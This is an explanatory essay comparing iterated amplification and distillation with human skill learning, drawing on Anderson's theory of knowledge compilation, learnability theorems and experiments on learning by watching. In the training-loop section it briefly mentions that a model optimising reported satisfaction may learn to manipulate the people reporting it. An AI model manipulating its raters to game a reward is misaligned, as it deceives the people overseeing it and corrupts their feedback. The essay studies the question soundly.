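# How training a network on amplified outputs differs from human skill learning

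## Human skill learning and iterated amplification: the comparison

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system to answer questions that are too hard for any one person to answer or even check. A human splits such a question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the current model, and assembles an answer from the replies. Researchers call this step amplification. Developers then train the model to produce that answer without the splitting and assembling. This step is called distillation, a general term for training a network to produce directly what a slower or larger system produces. The human then repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

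Human skill learning looks a good deal like distillation. A learner driver thinks about the clutch, the mirror and the gear lever in turn, and some months later can change gear while holding a conversation. Practice works for people, so if distillation works the same way, there is some reason to be hopeful about it. How much hope the comparison supports depends on the mechanics of each process.

### How instructions turn into a skill

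*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) sets out a theory of human skill learning that is exact enough to run as a computer simulation. The theory divides memory into facts, such as a friend's telephone number or the wording of a theorem, and productions, which are rules for what to do when a person has a particular goal and particular facts in mind. A fact affects what a person does only when a production retrieves it and holds it in working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at one time.

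Beginners have just been given the instructions, so they have facts about the task but no productions made for it. They rely on general productions that can follow any instructions by fetching and carrying out one at a time. Anderson calls this interpreting. It is slow and crowds working memory, so beginners lose their place and have to start again. Anderson recorded a high-school student learning the side-angle-side rule for congruent triangles. On the first problem that needed it, the student read the rule aloud, paused, went back to check the wording, and matched the two sides and the angle one at a time. A few problems later, the student named the rule almost immediately, without reciting it. Anderson calls this change knowledge compilation. One student's remarks prove little about the mechanism, but a theory of it has to explain why the student got faster, stopped reciting the rule,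 and seemed to apply it in one piece.

He explains all this with two processes. Composition merges productions that fire one after the other into a single production. Proceduralization takes a fact that the person kept having to retrieve and writes it into the rule. His example is dialling. Somebody who has to look up each digit in memory might start with these two rules:

- If the goal is to dial a telephone number, and this is its first digit, dial this digit.
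- If the goal is to dial a telephone number, and I have just dialled one digit, and this is the digit after it, dial this digit.

Mary's number is 432-2815. Composition merges the pair of rules into one that dials the first digit and then the second, though the person still has to keep the number in mind. Proceduralization puts the actual digits into the rule, so the person no longer has to remember them. The rule now says that if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3. Further practice extends the rule until it covers all seven digits. If every round of practice merges neighbouring pairs, seven steps become four, then two, then one. Anderson's general expression for the number of productions left after n rounds is N·aⁿ, where N is the starting number and a is the fraction that remains after each round.

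The finished rule is fast and frees working memory, but it can dial only Mary's number. The two original rules, which can dial any number, are still there, and the person usually still remembers Mary's number as a fact. Anderson mentions people who can recover a telephone number only by going through the motions of dialling it, but he attributes this to disuse. They forgot the number because they stopped needing it, not because compiling the rule erased it.

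Anderson also thought that the slow start protects the learner. Suppose a gullible child hears that you may assume that whatever you want has already happened. If the child stores this as a fact, it soon conflicts with the child's other beliefs, and the child can mark it as a lie. If the child stored it directly as a production, the child would stop trying to achieve anything. Because a bad procedure is harder to correct than a bad fact, compilation works gradually and only on sequences of steps that have succeeded. For a while, the person still partly monitors the steps and can notice if a check has wrongly been dropped.

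The two processes differ in pace. After solving about six geometry problems with congruent triangles, students keep using congruent triangles even where a much shorter proof exists. The automatic responses that Anderson attributes to proceduralization take hundreds of trials to develop. He inferred that people form a narrow rule only when the same task keeps recurring.

Anderson later gave up this version of the theory. According to Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, he did so because it lacked empirical evidence and gave the simulated learner too many chances to pick up faulty rules, some of which sent it into endless loops. Its replacement, production compilation, does the merging and the substitution in one operation and allows each rule at most one retrieval from memory. Taatgen and Lee illustrate it with mental arithmetic. To add 1, 2 and 3, a person first retrieves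 the sum of 1 and 2 from memory, then retrieves the sum of that result and 3, then gives the answer. The first two steps merge into a rule for adding 1, 2 and any third number, which directly retrieves the sum of 3 and that number. A further merger produces a rule that answers 6 when the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3. The older mechanism could have produced a rule that added any three numbers in a single step, which people cannot do however long they practise. The newer one predicts that people will learn 1 + 2 + 3 as a unit, because it comes up often, but probably never 9 + 3 + 4.

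Compilation narrows a strategy, but a very general strategy can still be fairly general afterwards, as Taatgen points out in *Production Compilation: A versatile cognitive mechanism*. A child who wants the past tense of a verb may recall an example, "work, worked", and copy its pattern. Compiling that episode yields the rule "add -ed", which covers thousands of verbs the child has never tried. In Taatgen and Anderson's (2002) simulation of this idea, described in *Why do children learn to say “Broke”?*, the new rule starts with a low estimated usefulness, and the model relies on it only after it has performed well against the older strategies.

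### The training loop

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train models on tasks where nobody can supply the right answers. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. People may judge the designs poorly, and evidence about how well each one works arrives ten years too late. Developers could train on something easier to measure, such as reported satisfaction, but a model that pursues that measure hard enough may learn to manipulate the people reporting it. Under the paper's approach, a person instead breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Each of those questions divides further, so at every level someone who could never settle the whole question only has to combine a few smaller answers.

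"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" uses H for the human, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the composite system, which is H working with several copies of X. In the experiments, a hand-written program played the part of H. One toy task uses a fixed shuffle of 64 items, σ, and the goal is to find where item x ends up after eight shuffles, written σ⁸(x). H asks X for σ⁴(x), receives some item y, then asks X for σ⁴(y) and gives the reply as the answer, since four shuffles followed by four more make eight. X then trains on the question "what is σ⁸(x)?" and this answer. Once X can give σ⁸ directly, H needs only two calls to reach σ¹⁶.

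The full procedure runs four processes side by side:

1. The system draws a question Q from a distribution D, and H answers it with X's help, asking k subquestions one after the other. The system stores a transcript, τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A), which holds the question, every subquestion with X's reply, and the final answer.
2. A second model, H′, trains on these transcripts to predict what H does: which subquestion comes next, and which final answer H gives.
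3. H′ takes H's place. The system draws more questions, answers them with Amplify^H′(X), and keeps only the pairs (Q, A).
4. X trains on those pairs by ordinary supervised learning, which means adjusting the network until its output for Q matches A.

H′ is used to save human time. It has to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, which Christiano and colleagues expect to take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. Using H′ also divides the learning between two models, which matters for the comparison with people. H′ learns the steps of splitting and combining, while X trains on the final answer A to a question Q without seeing the subquestions that led to it. Christiano and colleagues accept this deliberately. They call the decomposition an artifact of training and expect X to reach its answers in some other way, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole,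 which can be far more efficient than solving the pieces separately.

The distribution D has to contain both the questions people care about and every subquestion that comes up in answering them. If X trained only on σ⁸ and never on σ⁴, the composite would have no reliable answers about σ⁴ to use in working out σ⁸. D also determines how the network divides its limited capacity among kinds of question. For the toy tasks, the authors could choose a D that gave every subquestion a reasonable chance of appearing. For a realistic task, they say, the designer would have to construct D. A person practising a skill doesn't have this problem, because practising the whole skill includes practising its parts, as dialling a whole number includes dialling each digit.

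At first X answers at random, so its replies are useless to H. But H can answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those questions too, and the process repeats with harder ones. Christiano and colleagues write that X "chases this moving target". The target moves because any improvement in X also improves the copies that H consults, and therefore the answers on which X trains next. H′ has to keep training as well, since the replies it receives keep changing. To stabilize the process, they use an average of X over roughly the last thousand batches of training data in the composite, instead of the latest version.

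If all goes well, X ends up approximating the work of a very large team. With three subquestions at every level, the tenth level down has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, helpers. This assumes that, at every stage, a human with several copies of X does better than one copy alone. The advantage can be small, since X can learn even from a composite that is ten per cent better.

### Where the analogy comes from

Christiano and colleagues compare the composite system to an organisation, in which many people together outperform any one of them. The comparison to a single person's growing skill appears in work on Expert Iteration, a method they describe as closely related to their own. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* for the board game Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They borrow from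 psychology the distinction between System 1, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System 1 corresponds to a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. System 2 corresponds to tree search, a program that in their case simulates 10,000 continuations from the current position before each move. The network, or apprentice, plays games against itself to produce positions, and the search, or expert, chooses a move for each one. A new apprentice trains on the expert's choices and then guides the next search towards promising moves.

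"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" describes the training of the apprentice as "analogous to a human improving their intuition for the task by studying example problems". Anderson's learner instead improves by carrying out the steps, which Anderson calls learning from doing. The apprentice in Hex is closer to a student who studies a master's recommended moves, although the positions come from its own play.

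Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, compare their method for training large language models with human practice. For these models, System 2 means writing out intermediate text before answering, and System 1 means answering directly. Their human examples are driving to work, which takes conscious planning at first but is "compiled" into the subconscious with repetition, and tennis, which can become second nature. They also use "compile" for what they do to the model. The model answers each question several times using System 2. Where a majority of the attempts agree, the researchers keep the answer, discard the intermediate text, and train the same model to give the answer directly. Anderson took the term "compilation" from computing, where a compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run directly, but he added that people compile skills gradually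 and only through use.

Yu and colleagues extend the parallel to failure. Distillation failed on some of their tasks, notably hard mathematics, and they observe that people also cannot do some things without deliberate thought. The observation is fair, but it does not show that the two kinds of failure have the same cause.

### Four differences, and a test for each

Set beside Anderson's account of practice, iterated amplification differs in four ways that might matter.

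1. A person learns from steps that the same person carried out. X learns from answers that a composite system worked out, with H or H′ choosing the steps, and it gets the answers without the steps.
2. People show the effects of practice after something between half a dozen and several hundred repetitions, on Anderson's figures. Networks commonly train on many thousands of examples, and often on millions.
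3. A person who has compiled a rule still has the slower rules it came from. Training a network alters the same internal numbers that hold what it learned earlier, so new learning can wipe out old, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting that, Taatgen and Anderson wrote in 2002, nobody had ever demonstrated in humans.
4. A person who dials the wrong digits gets a stranger on the line. X's training targets are only as good as the composite that produced them, and no result from outside the system marks them right or wrong.

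None of these differences holds in every case. In the method of Yu and colleagues, the teacher and the student are one model, so all that remains of the first difference is the missing steps. Expert Iteration has an outside check, because a game of Hex ends in a win or a loss. Some human learning also involves little correction. Taatgen and Anderson's simulated child receives no feedback on its own past tenses, although it keeps hearing adults use the correct forms, and X has no comparable source.

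A difference between networks and people may be harmless, or even an advantage, so each one needs a test. Let x be how well the current model performs alone, c how well the composite built from it performs, and x′ how well the model performs after training on the composite's answers. The progress made in one round is then

x′ − x = (c − x) − (c − x′).

The first bracket is what amplification gained and the second is what distillation lost. If the model scores 70, the composite 80 and the retrained model 77, amplification gained 10 points and distillation lost 3, so the round raised the model's score by 7. If distillation had lost 12, the retrained model would have scored 68, which is worse than the original. Anthony and colleagues say the same two quantities control how fast Expert Iteration learns. They treat the expert's strength as an upper bound on the new apprentice's, which is a little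 too strict, since Yu and colleagues report some students that did better than their teachers. A difference between network and human learning helps distillation if it makes the gap c − x′ smaller than it would be if the network learned as a person does in that respect, and harms distillation if it makes the gap larger.

The gap between the model and the composite is not enough to judge a difference by, because the composite can be wrong. A model that copies a wrong answer perfectly has closed the gap on that question, but its mistake then becomes a subanswer in the next composite. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the program that played H returned a question mark whenever the replies from X were inconsistent or inconclusive, but an error shared by all the copies would get through if it contradicted none of their other answers. So whether a difference helps or harms also depends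 on whether it makes errors easier or harder to find and correct.

The same difference can pass the first test but fail the second. For example, a network that is free to ignore the human's decomposition may find a better route to the answer and so come closer to the composite. But when the network's answer is wrong, its direct reply contains no faulty step to identify. A person who misdials Mary's number can usually go back to the number and try again, one digit at a time.

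## Formal arguments: what can be learned from answers without the work behind them

The composite's work on a question forms a tree, with the question at the top and its subquestions below, which may have subquestions of their own. X did only some of the work in this tree, and it trains only on the answer at the top. It therefore has to learn the result of steps it didn't carry out, whereas a person who practises a skill has gone through every step.

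### Which parts of the work X did

Christiano and colleagues used recent versions of X itself as the copies, so by the time the network learns to answer a hard question, it has usually answered the easier subquestions. People build on earlier learning in much the same way, as when a pianist practising a difficult passage relies on scales learned years ago.

No copy of X sees the whole problem. Each copy receives one subquestion and returns one answer, without any record of why H asked the question or how H used the answer. In a 2018 talk, Ought, a non-profit research organisation, described a way to solve problems with a tree of human workers who are deliberately isolated in the same way. Each worker gets one question and perhaps 15 minutes, and knows only as much about the rest of the problem as the question and the answers to their own subquestions reveal. The aim is to keep all the reasoning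 in the record, so that none of it builds up unseen in anyone's memory. But human practice depends on what builds up in memory. In Anderson's theory, two rules merge because they fire one after the other in the same person's head. If one copy of X takes the first step and another takes the second, the two rules can't merge because neither copy has used both.

X doesn't choose the steps either, and much of human skill is deciding what to ask and how to combine the answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a very capable X might eventually be able to choose useful subquestions. Choosing them would then be another kind of question X is trained to answer, and this difference from human practice would shrink.

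The comparison with practice fails because the steps are spread across separate copies and because somebody else chose them. Using copies is not itself the problem, since they are only slightly older versions of the learner.

### Forty-five look-ups in nine layers

In the shuffling task, for example, suppose X must output where item x ends up after 45 shuffles. H splits an even power in half, as with σ⁸, and for odd powers uses σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))). Since 45 = 2 × 22 + 1, H asks one copy of X for σ²²(x), receives some item y, asks for σ²²(y), receives z, and looks up σ(z). H does this single look-up without X and always gets the correct answer. One round of amplification therefore takes two calls to X and one look-up.

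If X couldn't answer questions about σ²², H would have to split those too, into questions about σ¹¹, then σ⁵, then σ². Fully expanded, the calculation takes 45 single look-ups, each of which needs the result of the one before. Christiano and colleagues split questions only one level at a time and use X's existing answers for everything below that level, so nobody carries out the full expansion.

X then trains on the question "what is σ⁴⁵(x)?" and its answer. X is a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, and passes its input through a stack of layers. Six layers process the shuffle, and three more use the result to answer the question. Nine layers could not do 45 look-ups in a row if each look-up needed its own layer, so X presumably learns a shortcut.

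Repeated squaring would be one shortcut. Applying σ twice to all 64 items gives a table for σ². Applying that table twice gives σ⁴, and three more rounds give σ⁸, σ¹⁶ and σ³². Since 45 = 32 + 8 + 4 + 1, four look-ups in these tables then give σ⁴⁵(x), or fewer if the network has combined some of the tables beforehand. This suits a transformer, which can work out all 64 entries of a table in parallel. Christiano and colleagues also write the exponent in binary, so 45 becomes 101101, whose 1s mark the tables X would need. Another shortcut is possible because every item in a repeated shuffle eventually returns to its starting place. If x returns after nine shuffles, it is also back there after 45.

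We infer that X uses some such shortcut from the number of layers, since Christiano and colleagues measured only X's accuracy and did not examine its method. If the inference is right, X benefits from not having to follow H's steps. A person who practised one item in one shuffle until the answer came at once would have a rule that worked only for that case, like the rule for dialling Mary's number. X needs a general method because it has to handle a new shuffle each time, and H's method would not fit in its layers.

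### When training cannot find the shortcut

Training may be unable to find a shortcut even when one exists. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied a puzzle with this property, called parity. The network receives a string of d bits and must output whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Those positions make up half the string and are always the same, but the network isn't given them. In a string of eight bits, they might be positions 1, 4, 6 and 7.

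A partly correct guess about which positions matter predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. If the guess includes positions 1, 4 and 6 but misses 7, the missing bit changes the answer half the time. Networks normally learn by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each improve the output slightly, but on this puzzle small adjustments improve almost nothing. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million possible sets of 16 positions.

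If the training data include the steps (the parity of bits 1 and 4, then of bits 6 and 7, then of those two results), each step depends on only two earlier values and gets its own correction. Wies and colleagues proved that a simple network trained this way learns parity in a number of updates polynomial in d, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of d. Without the steps, the number grows exponentially, but this result covers only full gradient descent, which computes every update from all the data. Wies and colleagues note that a network updated from small random samples of the data can learn parity if it starts from specially constructed settings.

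They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on the puzzle. It had learned nothing from answers alone on 32-bit strings after more than two million updates, but it learned the puzzle easily when it was also given the steps.

The answers alone contain enough information. Each one gives an equation about which positions matter, and a computer can solve a few dozen such equations with ordinary algebra. So the steps are valuable here because they give gradient descent a signal to follow.

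Steps also reduce how powerful the network has to be. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, considered linear predictors, which weight their inputs, add them up and pick the symbol with the highest total. Such a predictor can't tell in one step whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. But it can first write down a third bit, c, which is 1 only if both are 1, and then answer yes if a + b − 2c is at least 1. Malach proved that linear predictors trained on suitable records of steps can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. No efficient learner can learn all of these functions from inputs and outputs alone, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Malach calls the number of intermediate symbols a learner needs its length complexity, and he shows that a richer class of models can learn parity with fewer. X gets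 no intermediate symbols, so it is the case where the model has to be richest.

### The price in examples and in computing

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) separates the extra examples needed when the steps are hidden from the extra computation. A teacher applies one rule T times, adding one symbol each time, and the last symbol is the answer. The student knows the family of rules the teacher's rule comes from, but not the rule itself. The family's VC dimension, D, measures its flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs on which its rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

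When students see only answers, the number of examples they need grows at most in proportion to D times T, and for some families it does grow that fast. If D is 10 and T is 1,000, there is a family in which any student with fewer than 5,000 examples will, for some rule, probably still be wrong at least a quarter of the time. Joshi and colleagues showed that when students see the steps, the number grows at most with the logarithm of T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) then showed that, for any family with a finite VC dimension, the number of examples needed with steps has a limit that does not depend on T. Roughly, this is because a record of a thousand steps contains a thousand uses of the same rule.

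The advantage of seeing the steps depends on every step following the same rule. Joshi and colleagues point out that if each step followed a different rule, the number of examples needed would grow with T, the number of steps, even if the learner saw every step. Hiding the steps also doesn't always increase the number of examples needed. Hanneke and colleagues showed that when the learner sees only answers, this number can grow with T at nearly any rate from not at all to proportionally, depending on the family of rules.

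Iterated amplification could probably handle a number of examples proportional to T, since H′ can produce them without using a human's time. The amount of computation needed can be a much bigger problem. One of Joshi and colleagues' examples is a rule that takes a weighted sum of the last d bits and writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold. When the training data includes the steps, finding suitable weights is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. When it includes only the answers, no algorithm can learn to predict them in polynomial time, provided that a certain class of simple circuits is hard to learn. That assumption follows from others that cryptographers rely on, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. The result applies to every learning algorithm, including those that search for a method different from the teacher's.

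This matters for X, because a student that is free to find any shortcut may still be unable to find one in a reasonable time. The encouraging theorems apply less well to X, because in all of them the trained model still goes through the steps when it is used. They would cover X only if it wrote out the steps as well as training on the transcripts, and that would make it slow again. The theorems suit H′ better, since it trains on whole transcripts and works step by step in use. For the shuffling task, H′'s training drew on only 7,000 calls to the program that played H, whereas learning the toy tasks directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

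X has an advantage over the answers-only student in the theorems because it also trains on the subquestions. It learns σ²² as a separate question before it has to learn σ⁴⁵. The equivalent for parity would be to ask about bits 1 and 4, then bits 6 and 7, then all four, so that the network would get the intermediate results as answers to earlier questions. The theorems don't show whether a network would reuse what it had learned from the small questions when it answers a large one in a single pass.

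The toy experiments can't settle the question either. X, the network trained on amplified outputs, learned all five tasks, but so did a network that Christiano and colleagues trained on the correct answers, with a similar progression from small problems to large ones. A better test would use a task that networks fail to learn from answers alone, such as 32-bit parity, and compare training with and without the subquestions in the data.

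A reader of Ought's talk raised a related objection, asking why people should split the work into tiny pieces, rather than let a few experts talk it through, if the next network trains only on the top question and its answer. The reader agreed that splitting makes sense when the whole question is too hard for a person, which is the case iterated amplification is meant for. Without splitting, there would be no good answer to train on. But the reader is right that splitting then helps only to produce the answer, not to help the next network learn it. Ought called training on questions and answers "insufficient". It expected that developers would also need adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which the network fails, and tools that let the composite examine the network's internals.

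### How many steps fit into one pass

Some tasks may have no shortcut short enough to fit in a single pass through the network. In a transformer, information moves up from one layer to the next, so the number of layers limits how many operations can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Making the layers wider lets the network do more operations at once but does not raise this limit.

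Repeating one shuffle 45 times is fairly easy because squaring works. Squaring doesn't help if each question instead gives a new list of 45 different shuffles of the same five items. The network could still merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, which shortens the list from 45 to 23, then 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1 in six rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers stays the same. Complexity theorists widely believe, though nobody has proved it, that no fixed number of layers of the usual kind can handle such lists at every length.

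Anderson's learner also merges steps in pairs, but Mary's number stays the same, so the learner can store the merged result and use it next time. When every question has a new list of shuffles, there is no repeated result to store, so practice wouldn't let a person answer instantly either. Distillation, much like human practice, is most likely to work where the same pieces recur or a real shortcut exists.

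A language model can get past the limit by writing out its steps, since each symbol it writes goes back in at the bottom layer and starts a new pass. Distillation removes this option. If a task needs a longer chain of steps than X can fit in one pass, the loss c − x′ stays above zero however long X trains. More rounds of amplification don't help, because they improve the composite's answers without adding layers to X. The experiments on direct answers address how often models fail to compress written reasoning in practice.

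### How mistakes spread

In the arguments so far, the student either learned something or failed to, but a student that has learned its teacher's procedure almost perfectly can still go badly wrong over a long sequence.

In off-policy training, a student learns from records of a teacher's work. If the student makes a mistake once in a thousand steps in situations like those in the records, its first mistake may lead to a situation the teacher never encountered, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 of a T-step task then results in T wrong steps, a first mistake at step 2 results in T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most 0.001 × T(T + 1)/2, which is about 5 for a task of 100 steps. Doubling the length of a long task roughly quadruples this limit.

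In on-policy training, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher says what to do in the situations that result. If the student's error rate in those situations falls to one in a thousand, it can expect 0.001 × T wrong steps in a task of T steps, or 0.1 in a task of 100. Doubling the length only doubles that number. One wrong step may still ruin the task, so having fewer wrong steps helps most where the student can recover from them. If only the final answer counts, the off-policy student is at less of a disadvantage. Wies and colleagues show that its chance of getting that answer wrong is at most the sum of its chances of error at each step. Experiments on networks, covered later, measure how much on-policy training gains in practice.

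People who practise are on-policy almost by definition. X's answers are so short that an early error has little later output to affect. In the shuffling task, for example, an answer is two symbols. H′ is more exposed because it trains on H's transcripts but then has to continue from its own subquestions, some of which H would never have asked. However, each question in these experiments took only three to ten calls to H′, so the quadratic growth in error matters little.

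X's mistakes spread up the tree instead. Suppose X's answer differs from the composite's on 1 per cent of questions at every power. H can work out σ² without X, so X is wrong on at most 1 per cent of questions about σ². An answer for σ⁵ needs two answers about σ², and X adds another 1 per cent when it learns the result, so the limit is 3 per cent. The limit rises to 7 per cent for σ¹¹, 15 for σ²² and 31 for σ⁴⁵. Further training can lower these limits by reducing the 1 per cent difference between X and the composite. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall in this way during training. X was always somewhat less accurate than the composite it was copying, and the composite was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was at the depth below.

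### What the student cannot see

A teacher may also know something that the student has no way to find out. If somebody flips a coin, shows it only to the teacher, and asks how it landed, the teacher will be right every time. A student that trains on thousands of the teacher's answers can learn only that heads and tails are equally common. If it has to choose, it will be right half the time, and neither more examples nor more layers will change that.

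Longer tasks can make this worse. Suppose the teacher writes down how the coin landed and then bets heavily on that result. In the records, "heads" appears only when the coin landed heads. A student that writes "heads" as a guess will therefore bet as heavily as the teacher did, although it never saw the coin.

In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the composite had no such advantage. X received the whole shuffle, while H could look only at small parts of it. H had the subanswers when it answered and X did not, but X could in principle work them out from the shuffle, whereas nobody can work out a hidden coin flip.

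The composite did make some random choices of its own. One task is to find the shortest route between two points in a network of one-way links, and one of its subquestions is which point to go to first. H collects two proposals, at least one of them from X, asks which is closer to the destination, and returns the closer one. Suppose there are two possible first points, only one of them right, and X picks between them at random. If both proposals come from X and the distances are correct, the composite returns the right point three times out of four. X isn't shown which proposals the composite drew, so it learns the average over them and gives the right answer three times out of four. The next composite improves on this average by again comparing two proposals, and is right 15 times out of 16.

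Human experts would bring back the problem of the hidden coin, because their answers can depend on who is answering. In its talk, Ought assumes for simplicity that all the workers are identical, while acknowledging that this is obviously false. One worker may have travelled on a bus route that another knows only from a timetable, and they may answer the same question about it differently. A network that isn't told who answered will learn a mixture of their answers. Someone practising alone mostly avoids this problem, because they have the same memories when they work through the slow steps as when they later skip them.

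### Learning while the work goes on

People also learn while they work on a problem. Ought considered a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier problems and built up concepts that help with this one. A series of workers with 15 minutes each never develops those concepts. Ought wasn't sure how to replace the missing concepts, but suggested that the workers start by writing out in detail what the relevant statements in the book mean.

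There is an argument that a network could not imitate the reader learning from the textbook while its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. A program might learn a video game by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds of play. Another network could train on a record of the program's moves and come to play as well as the program did by the end. But if the program kept playing, it would keep improving. To match that, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes, each building on the last, with a fixed number of layers and no changes to its own weights. By the same reasoning, a network might imitate somebody who has finished the textbook, but not the process of learning from it.

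One reply is that the network can write notes. It could explain a new concept in words it can process easily and read them back later, so that its first layers start from the explanation instead of working the concept out again. Notes also get around the limit on layers, as any written steps do. The counterargument is that notes are just more text to read, like another page of the textbook. A person understands the later chapters because reading the earlier ones changed their brain, while the network's weights haven't changed since page one. Neither side has a proof. How much notes can help probably depends on how much of the subject is new to the network.

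The argument doesn't rule out loops that keep retraining the network, such as iterated amplification, because retraining changes the weights. But it does apply to the composite within each round. While the composite works on a question, every copy of X is fixed, and the copies are connected only by the questions and answers that pass through H′. Any new idea has to come from those exchanges before X can train on an answer that uses it.

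That may be enough if the ideas are small, since the composite only needs to be slightly better than X. Learning a textbook could then take many rounds, each adding a little to what X can do right away. For this to work, every new idea needs some question that X can't yet answer alone but several copies can answer together. The author of a textbook orders the exercises with something like this in mind. In iterated amplification, whoever chooses the training questions has to do this, even in subjects that have no textbook.

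## Experiments on people and animals: doing, watching, thinking and forgetting

Unlike X, Anderson's learner carries out every step of a skill. But people also learn from work they didn't do, by watching demonstrations and reading other people's solutions, and they sometimes get better at a task just by thinking about it. The more they learn in these ways, the less reason there is to worry that X trains on answers it didn't work out.

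### Moving and being moved

The best-known evidence that doing matters comes from kittens. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and a mechanism moved the other whenever the first moved, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow drop under one side and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign of doing so.

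Hein and colleagues (1970) tested whether the riders had just become reluctant to move. They let kittens walk with one eye uncovered and ride with the other eye uncovered. The same kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, which reluctance can't explain but boredom might. In 1988 Walk and colleagues repeated the carousel experiment but gave some of the riders toy racing cars to watch. These kittens passed the cliff test without having walked, so walking may have helped the original kittens mainly by keeping them attentive.

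Experiments on people had equally mixed results. In 1958 Held and Hein asked people to mark the corners of a square while looking through a prism that shifted everything sideways. People who moved their own hands learned to correct for the shift, but people whose hands the experimenter moved did not. In a later version, people wearing prisms adapted if they walked around but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They also didn't adapt when they drove the wheelchair themselves, so being in control was not enough. However, several other laboratories found no difference between active and passive movement, and a few found that people could adapt without moving at all. One explanation is that people adapt once they notice that a hand isn't where it appears to be, which they can do no matter who moves it.

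Even if Held was right, X has an advantage over the passive kitten, which never found out what its own movements would have led to. When X trains on a question, it predicts the answer, and the error in that prediction determines how its weights change. Training therefore corrects X's answer, but not any of the steps. The kitten is more like a network that learns a game from a record of another player's moves, and researchers have since run that version of the experiment.

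### What people learn from watching

*The role of scheduling in learning through observation* (2000) reports two experiments, with 40 and 60 participants, in which people learned to solve complex puzzles by handling them, watching, or both. Those who only watched formed a picture of the solution that was "accurate but relatively nonfunctional". They couldn't make full use of it until they handled the puzzle, even though moving the pieces took little skill. People who alternated between watching and practising learned as much as those who only practised, with fewer practice trials.

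Studies of movement distinguish form (how a movement looks) from outcome (what it achieves). *Observational modeling effects for movement dynamics and movement outcome measures* (Ashford, Bennett and Davids, 2006) pooled many experiments with demonstrations. On average, demonstrations improved form by 0.77 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) but outcome by only 0.17. *Developmental effects influencing observational modelling* divided 55 such studies by age. Compared with practice alone, demonstrations improved adults' form by 0.80 but had almost no effect on their outcomes (−0.02). Children gained less in form (0.24) and more in outcome (0.48).

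These figures suggest that adults mostly pick up the form of a demonstration. X is trained in the opposite way, on the composite's results with no information about how the composite reached them. H′ trains on the transcripts, so it is closer to an adult watching a demonstration.

Watching also seems to teach a different kind of knowledge than practice does. *Mixing it up a little*, a summary of one laboratory's research on motor learning, says that demonstrations help people work out a strategy but don't change their automatic control of movement. Researchers test for automatic change by looking for after-effects. Someone who has adapted to a distorted view keeps correcting for it after the distortion is gone, and so misses in the opposite direction. Watching alone produced no after-effects. But people who practised on a quarter of their trials and watched on the rest had larger after-effects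 than people who practised on every trial, which surprised the researchers.

In Anderson's terms, people who only watch acquire facts about the task but few productions for doing it. We have less reason to expect this problem in distillation, because training directly changes what X outputs when it gets the question. X doesn't have to memorise the composite's answers as instructions and then turn them into behaviour.

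People who watch may also overestimate what they have learned. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) describe an experiment with about a thousand people. Some watched a video of a man pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes, while others read instructions or waited. People who saw the trick 20 times rated their own chance of success at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.1 for people who saw it once, an effect size of 0.50. Reading the instructions for a minute instead of five seconds made no significant difference to the ratings.

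Kardas and O'Brien then compared people's predictions with their performance on three other tasks:

| Task | Predicted, 1 viewing | Predicted, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (points out of 100) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Doing the moonwalk (rating out of 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (score out of 100) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

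None of the differences in actual performance was statistically significant, but the experiments were large enough to rule out gains as big as people expected. With darts, for example, the extra viewings raised predictions by 9 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for actual performance allowed a gain of at most 5 points.

Participants in these experiments watched one short clip repeatedly, for less than three minutes in total, and then had only a single attempt. Kardas and O'Brien point out that the extra viewings might still have helped people learn faster once they started to practise.

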